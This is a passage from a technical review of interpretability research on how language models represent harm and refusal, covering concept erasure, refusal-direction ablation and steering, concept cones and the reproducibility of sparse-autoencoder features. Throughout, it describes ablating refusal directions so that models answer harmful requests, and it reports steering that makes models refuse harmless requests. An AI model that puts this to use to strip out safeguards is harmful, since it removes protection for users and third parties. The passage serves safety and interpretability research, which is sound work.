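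#### Repeating the removal until probes fail

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this on what remains until no new classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words, the accuracy of a linear classifier for gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

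By such a count, harm would seem localized if one round were enough and distributed if it took 35. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) did one round for many subcategories of harm. It removed each probe's direction, trained new probes on what was left, and found that they were still highly accurate.

#### One projection is always enough

The count depends heavily on the method. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score for a class is the score it gives to the class's average activation. If the averages are equal, the classifier gives every class the same average score, and under the standard (convex) measures of error it can then do no better than always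 giving that score.

Their method, LEACE, equalizes the averages while changing the activations as little as possible:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the class averages can differ along only one line. LEACE therefore removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

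The two methods can differ greatly in how many dimensions they remove. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from the representations of BERT, an older language model, to erase information about 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and classifiers could still identify parts of speech better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single projection along the difference between averages matched 35 rounds of nullspace projection at removing gender from word vectors.

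So neither count measures how many features a model uses for harm. A single projection can always prevent every linear classifier from predicting a two-valued label, however many features contribute to it. Nullspace projection can take several rounds even if one feature is responsible, because each classifier's direction may differ slightly from that feature's. The accurate new probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* are therefore weak evidence that harm is distributed. Llorente-Saguer's large drop after removing one direction is equally weak evidence that it is localized, since he removed the difference between averages. A long series of successful probes does show that many separate directions each carry enough information to detect harm, and a later layer could in principle use any of them.

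Llorente-Saguer's detectors still did better than guessing after the removal. Differences between the fitting data and the test data could explain some of this, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that AUROC can be above chance even when harmful and harmless prompts have the same average score. Suppose every harmful prompt scores 0, nine in ten harmless prompts score −1, and the rest score 9. Both averages are 0, yet a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one 90% of the time.

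#### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues found, as they expected, that a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of nullspace projection. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that newly trained probes for toxicity still scored 99.2% after an intervention that matched averages. A transformer's MLPs are also nonlinear, so the model might still use information that no linear probe can find.

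The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE affected word prediction most at layer 11, while nullspace projection affected it most at layer 6. But nullspace projection had removed hundreds of dimensions, so they could not tell how much of that effect came from losing part-of-speech information. Ablating harm at different layers could easily mislead in the same way.

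### Damage that looks like a result

Belrose and colleagues also measured this kind of damage directly. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each erasure changes what the next layer receives. They compared LEACE with an older method, spectral attribute removal, which also prevents every linear classifier from recovering the label but does less to preserve everything else. The table shows how badly Meta's LLaMA 7B predicted text afterwards; higher numbers are worse.

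| What was erased at every layer | Prediction error (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| Random directions, as many as for parts of speech | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech, with the older method | 3.24 |

A model that ignores context and predicts from word frequency alone would score 2.90. Removing random directions had no effect, which suggests that the model uses parts of speech. But the older method raised the error by 2.55 bits and LEACE by only 1.04, so more than half of the older method's effect seems to be damage to other information. Anyone who had used only the older method, even with the random-direction control, would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

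For refusal, the clearest measurements of such side effects come from steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a single SAE feature for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by fixing its activation at 10 or 12.

| | No steering | Feature fixed at 10 | Feature fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
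| Safe requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The feature did what its label suggests, but the model also lost much of its general ability. At the higher setting, its score on the general knowledge test was not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. The researchers found no refusals among its answers to the ability tests, so excessive caution cannot explain the losses. On the multiple-choice questions, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. Steering a refusal feature in Llama-3.1-8B similarly lowered its arithmetic score from 79% to 61%.

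The lower scores seem to come mainly from forcing a feature to an unusual strength, whatever it represents, rather than from refusal being entangled with knowledge and arithmetic. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, the scores could fall even further, and Phi-3 Mini credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Ablation is usually gentler than this, so we can learn little from these results about how much damage a typical ablation does. They do show that an intervention can change refusal in the expected direction while damaging many other abilities.

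An ablation can also remove refusals by breaking the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one direction eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Of the other two directions he tried, one turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers and the other turned none. Checking the replies only for "I'm sorry" would have suggested that the first direction controls refusal.

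### Controls that separate the explanations

The most common control is to ablate random directions, but it is often too easy to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A harder test is to remove a direction that carries some other meaning, as Reblitz-Richardson did with a direction for text in the assistant's voice. Removing it changed one decision in a hundred in OLMo and left Llama's moral judgment at 75%. This is better evidence that the refusal direction is special than the random directions gave.

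Experimenters can also draw random directions that follow the model's own pattern of variation, but this can fail too. In a companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson reports that one dimension holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Nearly all the "random" directions then point much the same way, so comparisons with them are uninformative. Rescaling each dimension by its typical variation largely fixes the problem.

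Tests of ability have to measure something close to the concept being studied. The general knowledge, science and arithmetic tests that Arditi and colleagues used might well have missed the loss of moral judgment that Reblitz-Richardson found in Llama. For harm, the closest test is to ask the model whether a request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did while steering. Researchers would also need to read the replies to check that they are coherent.

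Fresh probes need their own check, because a probe that finds nothing may just be a poor probe. At the last token of OLMo's prompt, Reblitz-Richardson measured how far known moral directions lay within the space of the other moral directions. The known directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions scored as high as 0.56. A low score for the refusal direction at that token therefore could not have shown whether it had moral content. Similarly, if a fresh probe can no longer detect harm after an ablation, researchers should check that probes trained the same way can still detect something unrelated, such as the language of the request. If those probes also fail, the ablation has probably damaged the activations in general, not just removed information about harm.

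## Whether there is one harm direction or several

Researchers usually find a harm or refusal direction by pooling many kinds of request and taking a difference of averages, which yields one direction whatever the model does internally. To find out whether a model has several, they have to compute one for each kind of request and compare them. They have done this more often for refusal than for harm itself.

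### What the angle between two directions shows

The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.25 is well above chance if activations vary equally in every direction.

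Two directions can differ and still share a component. Suppose the vector for refusing to help with a crime is a = (1, 1, 0), and the vector for declining a task the model cannot do is b = (1, 0, 1). The first number is a general push towards declining, and the other two represent the reason for declining. The cosine similarity between the vectors is 1/2. Adding either vector to an activation pushes the model equally hard towards declining. But projecting a out of b leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still has half of that push. Two directions can therefore look interchangeable under steering but not under ablation.

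A cosine of 0.5 can also arise without any component that is specific to refusal. Researchers often subtract the same harmless average from the average of each refused group, so all the resulting directions start from the same point. If the averages of two refused groups and the harmless group are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The directions' shared component may then reflect whatever sets the harmless prompts apart, such as their topics or style.

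A large angle between two harm directions doesn't always matter in practice, either. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions to base and chat versions of the same small models. In Llama 3.2, the two directions were 39° apart, but using the base model's direction to detect harm in the chat model lowered AUROC by only 0.010 compared with using the chat model's own. In Gemma 3, the directions were 73° apart and AUROC fell by 0.057.

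### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, has the widest comparison of refusal directions. The team computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7B Qwen model. Some kinds involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others involved requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated the model as a person. One consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

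In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (cosine 0.92), while those for wrongly refused and incomplete requests were almost at right angles (cosine −0.06). Sampling error does not explain these differences, since directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of request had average cosines above 0.95. But most of the directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts, so a cosine of about 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

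#### Steering looks the same at high strength

The researchers next steered the models along each direction, using 200 test prompts. Without steering, the models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. They conclude that the directions act as a single control for refusal.

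That conclusion is partly a result of the steering strength they chose. When a model refuses almost everything, differences between directions are hard to see. At 30% of that strength, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts with some directions and 82% with another. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the directions converge to near-identical results at high strength. There was also an exception in Qwen, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at about half.

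The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all the refusals they classified cited its limits as an AI, even though the prompts were harmful. Steering it along the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies saying the request was unclear. The effect was weaker in Llama, whose refusals most often cited safety when it was steered along the first direction.

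These differences could reflect the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. To check, the researchers rewrote 32 unsafe prompts to keep their topics but ask for things the model could not do. Steering with the direction from the rewritten prompts raised refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the prompts to be vague had no such effect, so the directions seem to only partly track the reason for refusing.

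#### Ablation leaves some refusals in place

If all 11 kinds of refusal depended on one direction, removing a direction computed from safety refusals should have stopped the other kinds too. The table shows the share of requests each model still refused after the removal. There were 47 requests of each kind.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
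| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| General safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of non-safety requests after the ablation. That range is accurate for Gemma, but the other two models fell below it on some kinds of request. Llama also still refused 43% of one set of safety requests, so the results don't cleanly separate safety refusals from other refusals. The Gemma figures are the most reliable because the researchers chose requests that Gemma refused before the ablation, then used them on the other models without checking that those models refused them too.

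A second ablation test is harder to interpret because the paper's summary doesn't match its detailed results. In the detailed results, ablating a direction built from a plain mixture of all 11 kinds reversed an average of only 35% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model. The summary gives 70% to 87% for this direction, which would be good evidence for a shared component, but those figures come from directions built from other selections of prompts. The 87% for Qwen, for example, came from a direction built from a single safety dataset.

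The choice of prompts can matter even within one dataset. In Gemma, a direction built from one sample of that safety dataset reversed 76% of refusals, while a direction built from another sample reversed only 2%. Ten of the 11 single-kind directions reversed at most 4%. A direction that fails to stop other kinds of refusal may therefore be poorly suited to ablation, so its failure is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

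#### A shared core of features

The team explains the steering results with SAE features. They propose that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that each kind adds others specialized for its subject or style. In this account, steering along any refusal direction activates much of the core, which makes the model refuse, while the specialized features affect how it phrases the refusal. Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted features for seven categories of harm, as described earlier.

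Steering with the average output vector of ten refusal features made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts, depending on the kind of refusal. Random features had much weaker effects. This supports the claim that a small set of features can control refusal.

The evidence for the size of the core is weaker. For each of the 11 kinds, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 SAE features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. But an SAE like this activates only about 90 features per token, and the researchers looked at one token per prompt, so there may not have been 1,000 features that clearly distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. If there weren't, the lists would overlap partly because they contain the same uninformative features. Comparing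 shorter lists with lists made from shuffled labels would give a better estimate.

It is also unclear what the shared features represent. The researchers had a language model label each feature from the prompts that activated it most. One feature's label was about harmful communications when the prompts came from the combined data, but about unsupported media when they came from requests beyond the tested model's abilities. The shared features might respond to any request that the tested model should not simply carry out, whether or not it is harmful.

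### Separating harm from questions about the model

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, November 2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and the other for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. Khindkar and Povarova fitted a linear classifier to separate each kind from ordinary questions and took the classifier's direction. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75°. The usual refusal direction, computed as a difference between averages, had a cosine of 0.68 with the harm direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction. They interpret the usual direction as a mixture of the two.

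Each classifier used only ten prompts of each kind, and in 3,584 dimensions a linear classifier can separate so few points in many ways. The researchers therefore rest their case on interventions. For each direction, they set 250 associated SAE features to zero at layer 20 and counted refusals:

| | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 100% | 100% |
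| 250 harm features removed | 55% | 100% |
| 250 self-reference features removed | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect, and the model never refused ordinary questions in any condition. The effects are selective in both directions, so they can't be explained simply by one kind of refusal being easier to disrupt than the other.

The self-reference result is weaker than it looks, however, because the 35% comes from matching phrases in the replies. When a language model rated the replies by what they disclosed, the change was small enough to be due to chance. Many formal refusals had turned into vague deflections, so the ablation seems to have changed how the model refused more than whether it refused. Removing the harm features did increase compliance by the language model's ratings.

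Of the 15 harm features with the largest differences in activation, the researchers classified only three as directly about harm. Others related to biology procedures, programming or the form of a conversation. A selective effect from 250 features therefore does not mean all of them represent harm.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.2 to 2.8. They describe the second effect as about ten times smaller, but the increases differ by a factor of three, and the two word lists are not directly comparable. Part of the first increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which they counted as safety language.

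To check that the ordinary questions had not created the difference, they fitted a classifier directly between harmful requests and questions about the model. It separated the two perfectly, and ordinary questions fell almost halfway between them. This confirms that the groups differ, but it doesn't rule out that the shared starting point affected the cosine, because ordinary questions would also fall halfway if all three groups were equally far apart.

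The researchers ran the selective ablations on one model, with at most 20 test prompts of each kind. They found a similar angle in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and repeated the effect of adding the harm direction, but tested no other model family.

### Cones of directions, and a stricter test of independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the single-direction account in another way. They searched for as many directions as possible that affect refusal of harmful requests, rather than comparing different kinds of refusal. A direction qualified if adding it made the model refuse more and removing it made the model answer, with little change to its answers to harmless requests.

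They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ zero or positive

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in small models.

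Removing one of the cone's directions was often enough to stop refusal, which would not happen if the directions were backups for each other. They could be several inputs that refusal depends on, or different ways of disturbing a single later mechanism.

#### Right angles are not enough

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so the angle alone doesn't show whether they work independently. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along direction r and 4 along direction v, which is at right angles to r. Removing the v component leaves the r component at 2. But if the next layer normally adds half of the v component to r, the r component rises to 4 in that layer with v present and stays at 2 with v removed.

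Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B reduced activity along the other in later layers. Park and colleagues later saw a related effect with harm directions, described in the earlier discussion of refusal and harm.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer,

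cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In words, removing either one must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the network. They added a penalty for breaking this rule to their search and still found several directions that affected refusal, although each new one tended to have less effect than the last.

They then removed several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The effect on refusal grew with each direction removed, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual direction, which is the difference between averages. Removing several of the usual directions, taken from different layers, did not increase the effect in this way. This is probably the strongest evidence that refusal has more than one dimension, because removing more directions should not have increased the effect if they all represented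 the same mechanism.

It is less clear whether the model normally uses these directions as separate mechanisms. The search penalized interactions between directions, which partly explains their independence. The researchers also measured independence only at the last token of harmful prompts, and the directions might interact through other tokens. In one check, changing only the input text could reduce activity along one of the directions. This shows that the model's ordinary computation can change activity along that direction, but it does not show how often the model relies on it.

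The number of dimensions may also depend on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread its refusal activity over more directions and make removing one direction less effective. If a model's refusals all begin "I'm sorry", its refusal activity might look one-dimensional partly because its training examples were uniform.

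*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variation in activations took more dimensions for wrongly refused harmless requests than for harmful ones. But that number reflects every difference among the prompts, including their subject matter, so it is not a count of the directions that cause refusal.

### Violence, privacy and fraud

Most of these results concern refusal. The closest equivalent for harm itself is to compute a direction for each harm category at a token where the model encodes the content of the request.

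The most extreme result in favour of one direction comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), discussed earlier. They trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B for subcategories of harm such as racial hate, data theft and employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probe vectors.

That implies very high similarity. If n vectors of length one all have cosine c with each other, the best single direction accounts for

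(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

of their squared length. With 55 vectors, c has to be about 0.95 for this to reach 95%. With 11 vectors and a cosine of 0.5, like the refusal directions in Gemma, the best direction accounts for only 55%.

However, Shah and colleagues used ten prompts per subcategory and compared every subcategory with the same ten safe prompts, so all 55 probes may largely have learned to recognize those safe prompts. The probes' average accuracy fell from 90% on held-out data of the same kind to 65% on new datasets. There was also little sign that the model uses the shared direction, since removing it only raised the share of safe answers from 89% to 91%, as did removing all 55 directions. Steering had a much larger effect, but steering along a direction can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

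Park and colleagues made a better comparison in the steering experiment described earlier, because they matched each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as growing cannabis and growing tomatoes. They steered with the part of each category's direction that the general harm direction does not cover.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence (treated as one category) each made the model much more likely to say that a harmless request could cause harm. The effects were smaller for privacy violations and physical harm, and close to zero for fraud and malware. The general direction seems to capture most of what makes a fraud request harmful to the model, leaving mainly its subject matter, while hate and violence have further signs of harm that the general direction does not capture.

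The ranking of categories was nearly the same in the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. For refusals the correlations were only 0.59 to 0.80, which suggests that models differ more in how they act on the categories than in how they represent them. But the researchers scaled every category-specific remainder to the same length before steering, so the results show what effect each remainder can have without measuring how large it normally is. A remainder could have a strong effect when scaled this way but be hardly active on real requests.

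A shared component also fits the cross-category pruning by Orgad and colleagues, although that concerned writing harmful text.

Maruyama and Pace found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts in OLMo 3 7B, with privacy furthest from the general harm direction. LessWrong's automated screening rejected their exploratory report, so it deserves less weight than the papers. They also found some of the same pattern at the first training checkpoint, before the model could have learned what harm is, so part of the similarity between categories probably comes from shared vocabulary.

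### What "one direction" can still mean

The original finding still holds in that a single direction can control whether a model refuses. But that direction is not unique, since Wollschläger and colleagues found others that also work. It also may not have a single meaning, because the reason for refusing can change with the direction.

For harm, "one direction" is most defensible as a name for what different categories share. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this shared part is nearly sufficient for fraud but incomplete for hate and violence. Nobody has yet shown how many dimensions the model needs to recognize harm. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the search for independent directions, targeting the model's answer to "could this request cause harm?" instead of refusal, and using harmful and harmless prompts matched by topic. If removing the first direction left the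 model unable to judge any category, further directions would add nothing. If the model could still recognize violence but not fraud, the categories would depend on different directions, which cosines cannot establish.

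## Whether the spread lies in the model or in the tool

Counts of the features behind refusal vary widely, even for one model. In Gemma 2 2B, Yeo and colleagues selected seven refusal features, while Prakash and colleagues ablated sets containing 2,538 different features in total. Most of this gap probably comes from the selection rules, because the first team kept only features that mattered for every category of harm, while the second included any that helped on a single request. But both numbers also depend on the SAE, which is a trained network with its own size, training data and random starting point. If another SAE would have given a different number, the spread may be a property of the SAE as much as of the model.

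### How the size of an SAE changes the count

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and indivisible. Researchers had once hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. The paper compares eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

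Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE lacked the feature's information, the error falls. If it already had the information, the reconstruction includes it twice, so a direction that should have a value of 4 gets 8 and the error rises. They found features of both kinds. The smaller SAEs had missed some concepts, and the larger ones often used several features for something a smaller SAE had covered with one.

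Some features of larger SAEs also combine concepts, each resembling several features of a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colors and shapes, but harmful requests could work the same way. Suppose a model has one direction for each of three harmful topics (drugs, fraud and violence) and one for each of three forms of request (question, instruction and story). A small SAE might learn these six directions, with two features active on any request. A larger one might learn all nine combinations, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favors the second arrangement. A researcher would then count three harm features in the small SAE and nine in the large one, even though both were trained on the same model.

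Ablation would give different results too. Suppose a question about drugs has the activation

x = 3d + 2q

where d is the direction for drugs and q, at right angles to it, is the direction for questions. Ablating the small SAE's drug feature leaves 2q. The large SAE describes the whole activation with one feature of strength √13, or about 3.6, so ablating that feature leaves nothing, and the model also loses the information that the request was a question. On an instruction about drugs, the same ablation does nothing at all.

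To check whether real features are combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the output vectors of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. A feature for one kind of harm might likewise contain a general harm component, which a search for a separate general feature would miss.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and pick the one that suits their task. This is sensible for practical uses, but it doesn't show how many parts a model uses for harm. A small SAE may undercount them because it leaves concepts out, and a large one may overcount them because it divides and combines concepts. The number of features that DeepMind's probes needed to fit their training data, roughly 20, therefore depends partly on the SAE.

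### Several features for one direction

If an SAE divides one concept among several features, their output vectors may be nearly the same. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, measured how common this is in more than 600 SAEs. The researchers first ranked features by dominance, the share of an SAE's total activation that a feature supplies:

ρᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance on that token is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers averaged each feature's dominance over many tokens and treated two features as redundant if their output vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In about 72% of the SAEs, features in this quarter had more redundant partners than average.

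This matters for ablation because researchers looking for harm features often pick the ones that fire most strongly on harmful requests. If those are also dominant features in general, they are more likely than other features to have a near-duplicate that survives the ablation.

Such duplicates can arise through "feature sharding", in which two features write almost the same vector but fire in different contexts. SAE training penalizes features for being active, but it doesn't directly penalize two features for writing nearly the same vector at different times. Sharding can even help an SAE when training also discourages features that never fire.

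The redundant pair mentioned earlier, whose features rarely fired together, comes from the small model Pythia-160M. One feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose", and their output vectors have a cosine of 0.74. To test whether the two vectors have similar effects on the model, the researchers added each one to activations where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the logit of the same chosen word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the changes they produced had a cosine of 0.94. The later layers therefore respond in much the same way to what the SAE lists as two features.

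That is the right kind of evidence for attributing the spread to the SAE, but it comes from one pair of features and 18 prompts. A cosine of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42°, so there may be a real difference between the two vectors that this test did not detect. Sharding is also not the usual relationship between similar features, since only about 22% of pairs with similar output vectors fired at largely separate places. In another 15%, one feature fired mostly where the other did, as can happen with absorption.

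None of these measurements concerned harm, but sharding would explain how an SAE could have ten harm features when the model has a single harm direction. A researcher with a list of such features can check for sharding with little compute by comparing their output vectors. If all ten point in nearly the same direction, the SAE has split one direction into ten features that are active in different contexts.

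### The same ablation in a second SAE

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different features if they start from different random seeds. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed this in 2025 by comparing the features' directions. A more demanding check is to ablate a feature in one SAE, ablate its closest match in the other, and see whether the network's output changes in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, from November 2026, reports this check, but on networks that process images.

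The study's author, Karl Li, trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings. He sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them with features in the other four. If δ is the change in the network's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A second change that points the same way as the first but is half as large just passes, and so does one of the same size that points about 29° away.

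| Network and layer | Features in each SAE | Average active features | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Almost nothing passed in the controls, which used SAEs with random directions, SAEs trained on artificial data, or shuffled matches, so even the 12% is far above chance. But in the first two settings, most ablation effects were specific to one SAE, because ablating the closest counterpart in another SAE had a different effect.

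The size of the SAE also seems to matter. When Li used SAEs with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed the test. With half as many features on the same layer, 70% passed. The 41% figure comes from the data he used to design the test, so the comparison is not quite clean, but it suggests that features become less reproducible as an SAE divides the activations more finely.

Two features can also point the same way and still fail. On layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions did so. One reason is visible in the error at the edited layer, before any later layer responds:

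error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two output vectors, r is the ratio of the features' overall strengths, and ρ measures how much the features are active on the same tokens. If the vectors and overall strengths are identical but ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1, four times the limit. Two shards of one concept would exceed the limit because they are active on different tokens.

To test whether the second SAE had split the first feature into pieces, Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, which could put the pieces back together. This raised the number of passing pairs on layer 6 of DINOv2 only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. A weighted sum can join small features but can't cut a piece out of a broader one, so the second SAE may have had broader features in some cases and different boundaries in others.

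Single features may also be the wrong thing to compare. Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that subspaces recur across seeds where individual features do not. Suppose one SAE has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first describes the activation (1, 3) with strengths 1 and 3, and the second with strengths 3 and 1. Ablating the first feature leaves (0, 3) in one SAE and (−0.8, 0.6) in the other. Ablating both features leaves (0, 0) in either SAE, because both pairs span the same plane.

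If harm features behave like this, two teams using different SAEs could disagree about every individual feature and still agree about what the whole set does. Joint ablation would be more reproducible than single-feature ablation, in addition to its advantage when features compensate for one another. Nobody seems to have run Li's test on harm features in a language model, and the figures for text may be higher or lower than those for images.

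### Rebuilding a refusal vector

Researchers can check an SAE against a direction found without one. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, an online post from 2024, closely approximates a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini with a weighted sum of just two SAE features. Ablating the rebuilt direction affected refusal at least as much as ablating the original, without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. The texts that most activated the two features were consistent with refusal, and one feature seemed to respond mainly to apologies.

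This result seems to support the localized view, since it suggests that refusal can be both one direction and a very short list of features. The researchers doubted that it was robust. It rested on 100 samples and one safety classifier, and it got worse with more or fewer features. They had also trained eight sets of SAEs and used the one that seemed to rebuild the direction best. So at least one SAE can express refusal in Phi-3 Mini with two features, but another might need ten. Two other ways of choosing features picked the same pair, which supports the choice of features but not the choice of SAE, because all three methods used the same SAE.

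They were less successful with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In Gemma and Gemma 2, they found no small combination of features that reproduced the effect of the sycophancy direction. This could mean that sycophancy is spread out in those models, or that the SAEs lacked a suitable feature. As with a weak sparse probe, the failed reconstruction doesn't show which explanation is right.

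### Neurons, which need no dictionary

MLP neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies the same model has the same list of neurons. The model also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons aren't an arbitrary choice of axes. If harm turned out to be spread over many neurons, the seed or size of an SAE couldn't be the cause.

Many researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for this. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, though he calls this view a working hypothesis.

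His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published measurements the next month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the blocks chosen for a token and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, although some really did have several.

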